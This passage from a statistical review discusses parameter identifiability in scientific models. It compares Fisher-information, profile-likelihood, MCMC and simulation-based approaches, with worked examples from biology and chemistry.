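The first sum is the Fisher information multiplied by σ². The second depends on how strongly the predictions curve and how far they are from the readings. It is zero if the fit is perfect or if the predictions are linear in the parameter. If the model is right, it also averages to zero over repeated experiments, but in a single data set it can exceed the first sum in directions where the slopes are small.

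*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) studies how this term affects identifiability. Wang and Hao acknowledge that the matrix is not new. Numerical analysts call it the full Hessian, and statisticians call it the observed information when it is divided by σ². Their contribution is a theory of how far the best fit moves when the readings change slightly.

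If the Fisher matrix has full rank and the fit is perfect, a small error in the data shifts the estimated parameters by an amount at most proportional to that error. Wang and Hao prove that when the matrix is singular, the shift can still be bounded, but only in proportion to the square root of the error. This requires the predictions to curve in every parameter direction where their slope is zero, and to curve in a way that changes in the other parameters cannot reproduce.

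The function y = θ² near θ = 0 illustrates the result. If the reading is exactly 0, the best fit is θ = 0, where the slope is zero. If the reading is off by a small positive amount ε, the best fits are √ε and −√ε. An error of 0.01 in the reading therefore moves θ by 0.1, and an error of 0.0001 moves it by 0.01, so the experimenter must make the reading error a hundred times smaller to make the error in θ ten times smaller. The theorem does not apply to y = θ³ at 0, where the second derivative is also zero and an error of ε moves θ by the cube root of ε.

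Now suppose that the reading is −ν, a negative number that θ² can never reach. The best fit is still θ = 0, but the residual is ν and the loss is

½(θ² + ν)² = ½ν² + νθ² + ½θ⁴.

The term νθ² gives the loss a curvature of 2ν at its minimum, although the Fisher information there is zero. If the reading rises by ε, the best fit stays at zero until ε exceeds ν and then moves to ±√(ε − ν). Wang and Hao prove more generally that, when the residual is small, the best fit moves at most in proportion to any perturbation below a threshold proportional to the residual. Above that threshold, only the square-root bound holds.

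In this example, the model's failure to fit the data stabilises the estimate. That is legitimate if the residual is ordinary noise of the assumed size, but more worrying if it arises because the model is wrong.

### Signalling and HIV

Wang and Hao tested the theory on a model of the JAK-STAT pathway, in which an activated receptor modifies a protein called STAT, which then pairs up, enters the cell nucleus and returns. The model has seven unknowns: four kinetic parameters (p₁ to p₄), two measurement scales (s₁ and s₂) and the starting amount of STAT. Profile likelihoods were closed for p₁, p₃ and p₄ and flat for the other four. A criterion based on the full curvature, which needs no refitting, gave the same classification.

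That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the four flat parameters are linked by an exact symmetry. Changing the unit of STAT and adjusting p₂, s₁ and s₂ to compensate leaves the model's output unchanged, much like the change of unit in the drug model. The Fisher matrix is singular along this direction too, so it should pick out the same four parameters without any second-order term.

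Wang and Hao then removed the symmetry by working with products such as p₂ times the starting amount of STAT. One weak direction remained, mostly affecting that product. The Fisher curvature along it was about 10⁻⁶, and the residual term contributed about 10⁻³. Adding the residual term reduced the product's calculated sensitivity to data errors by about three orders of magnitude, and the product was classed as identifiable, though the least stable of the six quantities. The profile likelihood contradicted this result, because it levelled off on the right and gave the product no upper bound.

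Both results can be correct. The local criterion describes the response to very small perturbations, while the profile shows which parameter values are inconsistent with the readings at their actual noise level. In this data set the noise level was above the crossover, where only the square-root bound applies. The profile is the relevant result for finding the range of values compatible with the experiment.

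The second test used the amount of virus in the blood of two people recently infected with HIV. The model tracks uninfected target cells, infected cells and virus. Wang and Hao fixed the rate at which the body clears the virus and estimated the other five parameters. They compared intervals from the Fisher matrix and the full curvature with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples the posterior directly.

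| | Patient 3 | Patient 8 |
|---|---|---|
| smallest eigenvalue, Fisher matrix (without the factor 1/σ²) | 0.0000051 | 0.00031 |
| smallest eigenvalue, full curvature | 0.0048 | 0.00038 |
| width of Fisher intervals compared with MCMC | 25 to 31 times | 1% to 8% wider |
| width of full-curvature intervals compared with MCMC | within about 2% | 2% to 11% narrower |

For patient 3, the Fisher interval for the infection rate extended by a factor of almost 16 in each direction. The interval from the full curvature extended by about 10%, as did the MCMC interval. For patient 8, the two approximations were about equally good. So the Fisher matrix can be badly wrong for one patient and adequate for another, even with the same model and kind of data.

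But the narrow intervals for patient 3 depend on an implausible noise level. Wang and Hao set σ to 0.01 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which assumes each virus measurement is accurate to about 2%. Their reported loss implies that the fitted curve typically misses the measurements by 0.2 to 0.3 on that scale, a factor of about 1.6 to 2. If σ were 0.01, misses that large would mean the model was clearly wrong. If the noise is instead as large as the misses, all the intervals should be 20 to 30 times wider, and a quadratic approximation might not hold over such a range.

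The match with MCMC shows that the full curvature describes this likelihood well near its peak, but not that the readings determine the infection rate to within 10%. MCMC with the same assumed noise would give the same narrow interval, and that noise level cannot account for the residuals that supplied the extra curvature.

### Where linearised tests earn their place

Linearised tests remain useful because they need relatively little computation. Wang and Hao's largest example, a model of how the protein amyloid-β accumulates in 68 regions of the brain, has 136 parameters. A profile with only 20 points for each parameter would require 2,720 refits, each adjusting 135 parameters. The method in their appendix obtains first derivatives by solving 9,248 additional differential equations once, alongside the model. Second derivatives would require more than 630,000 further equations, even after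 removing duplicates.

The amyloid result also shows how much a large analysis can depend on its settings. With a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, switching from the Fisher matrix to the full curvature raised the number of well-determined directions from 65 to 90 and moved the age at which the model's predictions were most certain from 84.4 to 80.7 years. Most of that change in age came from directions below the cutoff, where Wang and Hao had to impose a prior to keep the uncertainty finite, so the shift could depend on both the cutoff and the prior.

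The Fisher matrix is also convenient for planning experiments, because calculating it requires only a guess at the parameters and no readings. An experimenter who guesses V = K = 100 can calculate that readings at x = 1 and x = 2 would give K a standard error of 583, while readings at x = 50 and x = 200 would give 0.50. This ranks the two designs correctly, even though the interval based on 583 is wrong. The guess matters, because if K were really 10,000, all four inputs would lie on the nearly straight part of the curve.

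The approximation becomes accurate at the better inputs. If the readings at x = 50 and x = 200 fall exactly on the curve, the Fisher interval and the profile interval for K both run from 99.0 to 101.0, because the predictions are almost linear in K over such a short range. A sensible procedure is to run the Fisher test first, then compute profiles for any parameter whose interval is wide enough for the curvature to matter, or for which the matrix is nearly singular. At least a few points of the profile are worth computing even when the Fisher interval is narrow, since the approximation can also make an interval too short.

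Once there are some data, profiles can also guide experiments. Wieland and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions along a parameter's profile and measuring where they differ most. In the saturation example, the acceptable fits all predict an output between 1.47 and 1.52 at x = 1.5, so another reading there would add little. At x = 1,000 their predictions range from 8.5 to 982, so one reading with the same instrument would give K an upper bound.

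### Where profiles go wrong

Each point on a profile comes from an optimisation, which can fail. If the refit stops at a local minimum, its χ² will be higher than the best one available. The profile may then cross the threshold too early, making a poorly determined parameter look well determined. Abrupt jumps in the profile or in the refitted parameters are a warning sign, and restarting the fit from several places helps.

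In *Parameter Identifiability in PDE Models of Fluorescence Recovery After Photobleaching*, Ciocanel, Ding and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty with a model of a protein in frog egg cells. In their experiments, a laser bleaches the fluorescence in a small square of the cell, and the brightness returns as unbleached protein moves in. The researchers wanted to infer how fast the protein diffuses, binds and unbinds, but the data give only the square's total brightness over time. In earlier work on similar data, estimated binding rates had varied by orders of magnitude under the same experimental settings.

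The fit could also depend on the starting guess, so the researchers simulated a grid of 3,645 parameter combinations and started the fits from the closest matches. They found that existing identifiability tests gave limited insight into this model, so they combined profile likelihoods with a change of parameters. This let them estimate the diffusion rate and a relationship between the binding and unbinding rates, rather than each of those two rates separately.

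Faster variants exist when full profiles would take too long. Wieland and colleagues describe one that adds a penalty for staying near the best fit and checks whether the parameter can move away without worsening the fit. This tests identifiability without tracing the whole curve, so it gives no confidence interval.

A profile can also miss a distant solution. For y = θ² with a reading of 1, the complete profile has low regions around θ = 1 and θ = −1. A program that starts at 1 and stops when it crosses the threshold on each side will report a single interval from 0.950 to 1.048. Only a search over the whole allowed range will find the other solution.

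The threshold of 3.84 comes from a large-sample approximation, and Wang and Hao warn that it may be unreliable when there are many other parameters relative to the amount of data. It is safe for the two readings of the saturation curve, despite the tiny sample, because the model is linear in V when K is fixed at its true value. The misfit therefore follows the χ² distribution exactly, and the interval covers the truth at least 95% of the time. When the refitted parameters enter a model nonlinearly, the modeller can check the threshold by simulating many datasets from the fitted model and counting how often the interval contains the value used in the simulation.

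Whether a profile bounds a parameter also depends on the confidence level. The saturation profile levels off at 0.03 as K increases, so K would have an upper bound at a confidence level of 10% but has none at 95%. A profile also cannot show the full shape of the region of good fits, because it follows one parameter at a time. Two-dimensional profiles, which fix a pair of parameters and refit the rest, show more of this shape, but a grid of 20 values for each parameter needs 400 refits.

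## Sampling the posterior

Sampling collects thousands of complete parameter settings, with more plausible settings appearing more often, whereas a profile keeps only the best fit at each value of one parameter. The modeller can use the same collection to plot the distribution of any parameter, pair of parameters or prediction.

Plausibility depends partly on a prior p(θ), a probability distribution that describes what the modeller knows or assumes about the parameters before the experiment. It also depends on the likelihood, which measures how probable the data would be at each setting. For Gaussian noise of known size, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−χ²/2). Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

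p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−χ²(θ)/2) · p(θ).

The posterior's normalising constant is an integral over all the parameters, which is too hard to compute for most models. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it by comparing parameter settings using the ratio of their posterior densities, in which the constant cancels.

### The procedure

1. State the prior, including any limits on the parameters, and the noise model.
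2. Start several MCMC chains from widely separated settings.
3. Discard the early samples and check that the chains have converged to the same distribution.
4. Compare each parameter's posterior with its prior.
5. Plot the samples for pairs of parameters as well as for each parameter alone.
6. Repeat the analysis with another defensible prior.

The noise model matters as much as the prior. In the HIV analysis, an implausibly small σ made the MCMC intervals implausibly narrow. A modeller who is unsure of σ can give it a prior and sample it along with the other parameters.

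The simplest MCMC algorithm, the Metropolis random walk, proposes a small random change to the current parameter setting. If the posterior is higher at the new setting, the chain moves there. If it is a fifth as high, the chain moves with probability one fifth. Otherwise, the chain stays put and records the old setting again. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

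Suppose we sample the posterior for the saturation curve with readings at x = 1 and x = 2, using flat priors, and the chain is at V = K = 100. If the algorithm proposes V = K = 110, the predictions hardly change and the chain accepts the move 99.7% of the time. If it proposes V = 110 and leaves K at 100, χ² rises to 19.3 and the chain accepts about once in 15,500 tries. The settings that fit well form a long ridge that is only a few units wide here, so the steps must be short. A random walk with steps of 2 units needs about 250,000 steps to move 1,000 units along the ridge.

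Wang, Han and Li (2026) show in *MCMC Methods for Parameter Inference in Structurally Nonidentifiable Models* that chains get stuck in this way in an epidemic model where health officials record an unknown fraction of cases. They propose two samplers that start from the results of a structural identifiability analysis. The first combines jumps within an equivalence class with steps to neighbouring classes. The second samples the identifiable combinations and then fills in the individual parameters. For y = abx, it would draw a value for the product ab from its posterior, draw a from its prior conditional on that product, and compute b.

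Both samplers converged faster than standard MCMC in the numerical examples, but they add no information about a or b. As Wang and colleagues point out, the likelihood is constant along each equivalence class, so the prior alone determines how the posterior is distributed within that class.

### Checking convergence

A chain can look stable because it has converged or because it is stuck. The usual check compares several chains using R̂, which is roughly the standard deviation of the pooled samples divided by the typical standard deviation within a chain. If the chains cover the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1.

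In the earlier example y = θ², a reading of 1 with σ = 0.05 gives a posterior with two narrow peaks, at θ = 1 and θ = −1. If two of four chains settle on each peak, the pooled standard deviation is about 1 and the standard deviation within each chain is about 0.025, so R̂ is about 40. But if all four chains start near θ = 1, R̂ will be close to 1 and will not reveal the second peak. The starting points should therefore be widely spread.

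In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found that the traditional R̂ misses other failures. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, giving one chain a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to reach the tails of the distribution. In all 1,000 repetitions, R̂ stayed well below 1.1, the usual limit. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks and checks whether the chains have the same spread.

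Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains, an R̂ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, meaning that the correlated draws contain at least as much information as 400 independent ones. When chains are stuck on well-separated peaks, the effective sample size computed across chains falls to roughly the number of peaks found, while the value computed from a single chain can be far too high. For interval estimates, they advise checking the tails separately, because chains can settle in the middle of a distribution long before they have covered its extremes.

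A sampler can converge perfectly on a model whose parameters are not identifiable. For example, a quantity might decay according to dx/dt = −abx, with flat priors on a and b between 0 and 10. The data can determine only the product ab, but the priors confine the values of a and b that fit the data to a curve short enough for a sampler to cover. Stan, a widely used sampling program, has fitted this model without giving any warnings.

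Conversely, chains may give different values for V and K separately but the same values for V/K, so R̂ is worth computing for identifiable combinations and predictions. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) extends R̂ in this way for Bayesian neural networks, whose individual weights are especially hard to sample.

### The saturation curve with flat priors

Suppose the modeller gives K a flat prior from 0 to 1,000 and V a flat prior from 0 to 20,000. What does the posterior for K look like after the readings at x = 1 and x = 2?

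With K fixed, the prediction is V multiplied by x/(K + x), so the likelihood is a bell curve in V, centred on the best-fitting V. Once K is large, the standard deviation of this bell curve is about

σK/√5 ≈ 0.022K.

The posterior density of K is proportional to the area under the bell curve, which depends on its height and width. Once K exceeds about 50, the height hardly changes because the profile is almost level, but the width keeps growing in proportion to K. The density therefore rises roughly in proportion to K up to the cap.

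A density proportional to K between 0 and a cap C has a mean of 2C/3, so the posterior mean is about 667 with a cap of 1,000 and about 6,670 with a cap of 10,000. The modeller could report the first result as K = 667 ± 236, which looks like an ordinary measurement. Its 95% interval, from about 160 to 990, excludes K = 100, the value that generated the readings and fits them perfectly.

Comparing the posterior with the prior is not enough to expose the problem. The readings fit K = 100 slightly better than K = 1,000, yet the posterior has moved towards larger K and is narrower than the prior, which had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 289. Large values of K gain probability only because a wider range of V fits at each of them.

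Another prior changes the answer completely. The second pair of rows below uses priors that are flat in log V and log K, with lower limits of 1:

| Prior | Cap on K | Mean of K | 95% interval for K |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat in V and K | 1,000 | 667 | 160 to 990 |
| flat in V and K | 10,000 | 6,670 | 1,600 to 9,900 |
| flat in log V and log K | 1,000 | 224 | 10 to 900 |
| flat in log V and log K | 10,000 | 1,480 | 11 to 8,500 |

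The logarithmic prior removes the upward slope, but the upper end of the interval still depends on the cap. Only the lower limit, about 10, depends strongly on the readings. The ratio V/K is far more stable, with most samples between 0.9 and 1.1 under all four priors. If the experimenter had taken the readings at x = 50 and x = 200 instead, all four priors would reproduce the profile interval for K, 99.0 to 101.0.

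Data cloning is another way to detect the prior's influence. The modeller pretends to have made every observation k times and samples again. If the data identify a parameter, its posterior variance eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In the decay model, the variance of ab shrinks this way, but the variance of a levels off. On the saturation curve, the variance of K also shrinks once there are enough copies, because K is structurally identifiable. The copies are only a diagnostic, so the modeller should not report the narrower intervals they produce.

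### Ridges, separate modes and pile-up

When V is plotted against K, the saturation samples form a ridge, a thin band along V ≈ 0.98K, although the separate histograms of V and K are broad. A ridge suggests that parameters compensate for one another and that the data determine a combination of them. If the ridge is curved, as it is for ab = 6, a correlation coefficient understates how tightly the parameters are linked, so the modeller needs to look at the plot.

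Separate clusters of samples, or modes, suggest that several distinct explanations fit the data. For the sum of two decays with rates 1 and 5, the samples cluster around (1, 5) and (5, 1), and the histogram of either rate has two peaks. The posterior mean is (3, 3), which fits the data badly. The two clusters are real alternatives unless the decays are interchangeable. A chain can also get trapped in a mode that fits poorly, so the modeller should compare how well each cluster fits.

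When samples pile up at a prior boundary, the histogram rises all the way to the boundary, as K's does at its cap. The remedy is to move the boundary and sample again. If the pile-up moves with it, the data probably give no bound on that side. If the histogram now rises and then falls, the old boundary was excluding values that fit the data well. Some boundaries have a physical basis, however. A rate cannot be negative, and a pile-up at zero may mean that the process is absent or too slow to detect.

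*Bayesian Analysis of Interpretable Aging across Thousands of Lithium-ion Battery Cycles* (2025) sorts the parameters of a battery model by the shape of their posteriors. Parameters with bounded posteriors count as identifiable, and those with uniform posteriors are in no identifiable combination. Some posteriors have a peak on top of a plateau. The peak comes from identifiable combinations that include the parameter, and the plateau comes from combinations that leave it out.

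Researchers can use joint plots to answer a practical question even when no single parameter is identifiable. Warne, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty quantification to identify population level vaccine hesitancy behaviours*, built an epidemic model in which reported cases, deaths and vaccinations influence people's willingness to be vaccinated. They wanted to distinguish hesitancy from slow supply. They often could not identify the individual hesitancy parameters from the data, but the correlations between them in the posterior showed whether hesitancy was present and gave some indication of its cause. They simulated their data from the model they fitted, so the study does not show how well the method works on a real population.

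### Calcium binding to calmodulin

Calmodulin is a protein with four binding sites for calcium. Biochemists usually describe the binding with four constants, K₁ to K₄, one for each successive step. Several laboratories have measured similar binding curves, but some of their published constants differ more than 25-fold.

To test whether noise explained the disagreement, biophysicists repeated the fit on a noiseless curve computed from one laboratory's constants. The four constants are structurally identifiable, since the regression's design matrix has full rank. Yet each could vary over more than four orders of magnitude while changing the predicted curve by no more than 1% (root mean square), about the best precision a real binding experiment can achieve. The constants were nearly equal in one excellent fit, but in another they differed enough to imply strong cooperation between the sites.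 Laboratories could therefore infer different mechanisms even when they agreed about the curve.

The biophysicists used MCMC on smaller versions of the problem. For the receptor with two binding steps, they added noise to the curve for (K₁, K₂) = (75, 1,500) and sampled the posterior. The samples formed a curved band, with K₁ probably between 50 and 250 and K₂ between 500 and 3,500. These ranges bound the parameters, but the strength of cooperation is still unclear because the band includes both (50, 3,000), where K₂/K₁ is 60, and (200, 600), where it is 3.

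They also compared two simulated chemical reactions. For a scheme with three states and four rates, 50,000 samples stayed in a small region around the true rates. For one with five states and eight rates, the quality of fit settled quickly, but most of the rates kept drifting across wide ranges over 100,000 samples. A steady fit with drifting parameters is a useful warning that the data may not identify them, though the drift may take a long time to appear if the chain mixes slowly.

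### A posterior that cannot be sampled

If the modeller removes the cap on K and keeps the flat prior, the posterior density of K keeps rising as K increases, so the area under it is infinite. Such a posterior is improper, meaning that it is not a probability distribution. The chains therefore have nothing to converge to, and any summary of their samples depends on when the modeller stops them.

*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2012) describes this problem in a model of the hormone erythropoietin and its receptor. The model has six differential equations and ten unknowns. The first data set contained measurements of the hormone outside the cells and on their surface. Profiles of the posterior showed that four of the nine parameters of interest were structurally unidentifiable, two were practically unidentifiable and three were identifiable.

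To make sampling possible, the researchers limited every parameter to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, with a prior that was flat on a logarithmic scale. A simple random walk still failed to converge. A sampler that uses the local slope and curvature of the posterior did converge, and its results mostly agreed with the profiles. The exception was kₜ, the rate at which cells take in unoccupied receptors. Its best-fitting value was about 0.016 per minute, but most of the samples were above 1, where the profile was flat.

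The researchers then added measurements of the hormone inside the cells and direct measurements of three parameters. All the parameters became identifiable, and the two methods agreed. The new estimate of kₜ was about 0.033 per minute, close to the earlier best value and far from most of the earlier samples.

Raue and colleagues conclude that MCMC can be inaccurate when parameters are unidentifiable, even if the posterior is proper. The prior is a more likely cause of the problem than the sampler. They report that the better sampler had converged, so its samples presumably represented the posterior it was given. That posterior included a vast region of large kₜ only because the artificial limits allowed it, much as a high cap on K favours a large K. The first profile had not excluded large values of kₜ either, but it did not assign them most of the probability.

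They advise computing profiles before sampling. For the first data set, the profiles took about five minutes and a million samples took 18.5 hours. With the additional data, these times fell to one minute for the profiles and 20 minutes for the samples.

### When the likelihood cannot be computed

MCMC needs the likelihood, or at least likelihood ratios. For many models, the modeller can simulate data but cannot calculate the probability of a given data set, for example because the simulation involves many hidden random events. Simulation-based inference estimates the posterior from simulations alone.

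An early version, approximate Bayesian computation, draws parameters from the prior, simulates data with them and keeps those whose output is close enough to the measurements. *Hodgkin–Huxley revisited* (Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues, 2015) applied it to Hodgkin and Huxley's original recordings of squid nerve. At fixed voltages, the channels' opening and closing rates had tight posteriors around the published values, but some of the constants that describe how those rates depend on voltage were much less certain.

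The potassium results also show how single-parameter intervals can mislead, since a setting can fit acceptably and still lie in a thinly sampled part of the accepted region. Hodgkin and Huxley's five published constants gave an error of 0.642, within the range of 0.559 to 0.794 for the settings that Daly and colleagues accepted. Yet three of the five fall outside their 90% posterior intervals. One is 10, for example, while its interval runs from 27.1 to 62.1.

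Newer methods train a neural network to approximate the posterior. The modeller draws many parameter settings from the prior, simulates each one and reduces the output to a list of summary features. The network maps these features to a probability distribution over parameters, and training adjusts it to assign high probability to the settings that generated them. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, this distribution approaches the true posterior given the features. Poorly chosen features can discard information about a parameter and make it look unidentifiable.

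In *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology*, Bernaerts, Deistler and colleagues (2025) used this approach for 955 neurons from the mouse motor cortex. Their Hodgkin-Huxley model had 13 free parameters, including the densities of several ion channels. They described each voltage recording by 23 features, such as the number of spikes and the delay before the first one. They ran 15 million simulations and trained the network on the roughly 7 million that had a defined value for every feature. The trained network could then return a posterior for any neuron without further simulations, whereas MCMC would need a new run for each.

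At first, many parameter settings drawn from the posteriors produced voltage traces unlike the recordings, and about 18% produced traces with an undefined feature, for example because the simulated neuron never fired. The cause was a small but systematic mismatch between model and data. The real neurons' features lay in a region that the simulations hardly covered, so the network had to extrapolate, and it sometimes gave high probability to settings that did not reproduce the recording.

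The researchers had already added a parameter that changes how fast some channels respond, which reduced the mismatch without removing it. They then trained the network only on simulations close to the recordings and added a little random noise to the features. The table gives the average distance between simulated and recorded features, after putting all the features on a common scale:

| Training data | Distance, most probable setting | Distance, posterior draws | Posterior draws with an undefined feature |
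|---|---|---|---|
| all usable simulations | 6.24 | 6.63 | 17.7% |
| nearby simulations | 5.11 | 5.70 | 20.9% |
| nearby simulations with noise | 4.35 | 5.11 | 6.2% |

Adding noise brought the traces closer to the recordings and reduced the failures, while selecting nearby simulations only brought the traces closer. The noise also helped on a second set of 4,107 neurons from the visual cortex. Even so, the repaired network's most probable setting gave simulations much farther from the recordings than the closest ones in the original library, which were only 2.63 away on average. Adding noise also makes the network's posteriors behave as if the features had been measured with extra error, so their width depends partly on how much noise the researchers chose to add.

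Gene expression provided some outside evidence about the fitted parameters. A linear model using about 25 genes explained 17% of their variance in held-out neurons. *Kcnc1*, which encodes part of a potassium channel, helped predict the density of that channel. But the parameter that gene expression predicted best was the one added to reduce the mismatch. A fitted parameter can therefore reflect a real difference between cells without being a good estimate of the physical quantity it is named after.

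### Checking calibration

A calibration check tests the whole inference procedure on cases with known answers. The modeller draws a parameter setting from the prior, simulates data from it, computes the posterior and records whether the 90% interval contains the true value. Over many repetitions, about 90% of the intervals should contain it. If only 60% do, the procedure is overconfident.

A more detailed version records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. The ranks should be spread evenly. If they cluster at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the posteriors are too wide. These checks take little compute with a trained network, which returns each posterior almost at once, but MCMC needs a new run for every repetition.

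Good calibration does not imply that the data are informative. A procedure that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass a calibration check. The flat-prior analysis of the saturation curve would also pass, despite excluding the true K of 100, because calibration is averaged over the prior. Its intervals exclude the true K too often when K is small, but small values are rare under a prior that is flat up to 1,000, and at larger K the intervals include the true value more often than their stated probability.

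Calibration on simulated data also cannot detect that the model is wrong. The cortical network could have been perfectly calibrated on simulated neurons and still have failed on real ones. Bernaerts and colleagues detected the failure with a posterior predictive check, in which they simulated from each neuron's posterior and compared the result with its recording. But even when every sample reproduces the recording, the posterior may leave out many other good fits, which this check cannot detect. A modeller who uses simulation-based inference therefore needs both checks.

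### Does a proper prior make a parameter identifiable?

If the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1, the posterior is normally proper too, and every parameter has a finite credible interval even when the data contain little information about it. Researchers disagree about whether this solves the identifiability problem.

*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) treats adding a prior as a solution to non-identifiability. The method finds the directions in parameter space that the data leave undetermined and adds a Gaussian prior along them. With this prior included, the Fisher matrix has full rank, and the framework classes the parameters as practically identifiable.

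Suppose that y = (a + b)x, that a and b have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that precise data give a + b = 2. The posterior for a then has a mean of 1 and a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4, which more data will not narrow. If the prior standard deviation were 10, the interval would be about −13 to 15. If the true values are a = 5 and b = −3, the first interval excludes the true value of a, and more data will not correct the error.

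An older definition keeps the prior and the data apart. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) attributes it to the statistician Philip Dawid, who split the parameters into two groups, θ₁ and θ₂. The second group is unidentifiable if, once θ₁ is known, the data do not change the distribution of θ₂:

p(θ₂ | θ₁, data) = p(θ₂ | θ₁).

In the decay model, θ₁ is the product ab and θ₂ is a. Suppose the data show that ab = 6. Since b cannot exceed 10, a must be at least 0.6, and its mean falls from 5 under the prior to about 3.3. So the data change the modeller's beliefs about a, but only through the product and the prior. *The Bayesian Way* cites the econometrician Dale Poirier for the general point that a parameter can be unidentifiable and still have a posterior that differs from its prior.

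Much of the disagreement is about what "identifiable" should mean. If it means that behaviour alone fixes the parameter, no prior can make *a* identifiable in this model. A prior can make it identifiable if the term means that all the modeller's information together confines the parameter. Whether using that prior is legitimate depends on where it came from. If a separate experiment measured *b* as 3.0 ± 0.1, using that measurement as a prior gives *a* ≈ 2, and this result is as trustworthy as the measurement. A cap of 1,000 chosen to make the chains converge provides no evidence about the parameters.

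Wang and Hao offer a two-part criterion that guards against the second case. First, the posterior interval must be no wider than a tolerance the modeller sets in advance, and the prior interval must be wider than that tolerance. Second, the posterior profile, computed like a profile likelihood but with the prior included, must fall to zero on both sides of its peak. For the saturation curve with flat priors and a cap of 1,000, the shortest 95% interval for K is 950 wide before the readings and about 776 wide after them. With a lax tolerance of 800, K would pass the first test but fail the second, because its profile levels off to the right of the peak.

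## What to do when the parameters are not identified

The right response to an unidentified parameter depends on why the modeller wanted it. If they only want predictions, the model may already be good enough. If they need the value of K itself, they need an independent measurement or a different experiment. Repeating the same readings can eventually resolve practical non-identifiability, but never the structural kind.

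### Reporting the identified combinations

The easiest option is to report the quantities that the data do determine. For y = abx, that is the product ab. For the saturation curve, the readings at x = 1 and x = 2 put no upper bound on K, but the profile for the ratio V/K gives a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 1.23. This ratio sets the speed of the reaction at low concentrations, so a biochemist who works only at low concentrations doesn't need separate values of V and K.

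In larger models, it is harder to spot which combinations of parameters the data determine. *Invariant Image Reparameterisation* (Maclaren, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) shows when derivatives at a single parameter setting are enough to find them. Suppose that each of n trials succeeds with a small probability p, and that an experimenter records only the number of successes. Its mean and variance are both close to np. Small changes in n and p leave np unchanged when they are in the proportion n : −p, which varies between settings. On a logarithmic scale, the proportion is 1 : −1 everywhere, because log(np) = log n + log p. The matrix of derivatives at one setting is then enough to show that the data determine np but not n/p.

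The shortcut works fully only if some such rescaling of each parameter turns the combinations into fixed sums. When the data depend on n₁p₁ + n₂p₂, a first pass shows only that the two products matter. A second pass, starting from those products, shows that the data depend only on their sum.

Maclaren and colleagues also analysed the repressilator, a synthetic circuit in which each of three genes makes a protein that represses the next gene. Their version has 18 parameters, and the experimenter measures only the three messenger RNAs that encode the proteins. The matrix had rank 15. Each protein accounts for one missing dimension, because doubling both its production rate and the amount needed for repression doubles the protein but leaves every RNA curve unchanged. Ideal data would therefore determine the ratio of those two parameters for each protein, along with the other 12 parameters. With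 noisy data, the profile for one of the ratios was bounded, but several other parameters hit their preset limits along it, so the width of the interval depends partly on those limits.

### Fixing a parameter from outside

If another experiment has measured one of the parameters, the modeller can fix it at that value and fit the rest. Suppose a separate experiment on the same enzyme gives K = 100 ± 10. With K fixed at 100, the two low readings give V = 100 ± 2.3. This standard error is calculated as if K were exact, and including K's uncertainty raises it to about 10.

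Borrowed values are riskier. If the modeller takes K = 200 from a related enzyme, the fit gives V = 198 ± 4.5 and matches both readings closely. The error in K causes a compensating error in V, which the modeller cannot detect from the fit. At x = 200 this model predicts 99, but the true output is 67.

Maclaren and colleagues warn that modellers often set several poorly identified parameters to arbitrary values, which can jointly contradict the data even if each value is acceptable alone. For example, if y = abx fits the data only when ab = 6, setting a to 1 is harmless because b can be 6, but setting both to 1 contradicts the data.

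### Moving the input

The saturation curve needs only one further reading, provided that it is in the right place. The settings that fit the first two readings give these predictions at x = 200:

| K | Predicted y at x = 200 |
|---|---|
| 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 164 |
| towards infinity | 196 |

The noise is still 0.05, so almost any result will rule out most of the entries in the table. If the reading falls on the true curve, at 66.7, the 95% profile interval for K shrinks from everything above 7 to between about 94 and 107, with a standard error of about 3.5. The experimenter would need about 27,600 pairs of readings at x = 1 and x = 2 to reach the same precision.

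Most of the remaining error comes from the low readings, which determine the initial slope only to within about 2%. A fourth reading should therefore go between the extremes. A reading at x = 50 would reduce the standard error to about 0.5.

The choice of 200 works because K is 100. If V and K were both above about 4,300, the curve would still be so nearly straight at x = 200 that the extra reading would not put an upper bound on K. The experimenter would then have to measure at an even higher concentration, if the substance dissolves at that concentration and the enzyme tolerates it.

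### Designing an experiment around interval widths

With one curve and one extra reading, a table of predictions is enough. For experiments with more choices, Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) search for the design that gives the shortest 95% profile interval in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*. They guess the parameter values, simulate the data a candidate experiment would produce, compute the profile and adjust the experiment. They prefer this to designs based on the Fisher information matrix.

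Their main example is a population of C cells that divide at rate r, die at rate δ and compete for space or food:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K) − δC = (r − δ)C − (r/K)C².

Here K is the carrying capacity, the population at which growth would stop if no cells died. A growth curve determines only two coefficients, r − δ and r/K, which are not enough to find the three unknowns r, δ and K. For example, r = 0.45 and δ = 0.15 per hour with K = 3,900 cells per square millimetre give the same curve as r = 0.3, δ = 0 and K = 2,600.

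Suppose the experimenter can change one of the three parameters by a known amount u for part of the experiment. Cutting nutrients might lower K, a signalling protein might raise r, and a toxin might raise δ.

| Change | Coefficient of C | Coefficient of −C² | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower K by u | r − δ | r/(K − u) | r, and so all three |
| raise r by u | r + u − δ | (r + u)/K | K, and so all three |
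| raise δ by u | r − δ − u | r/K | nothing |

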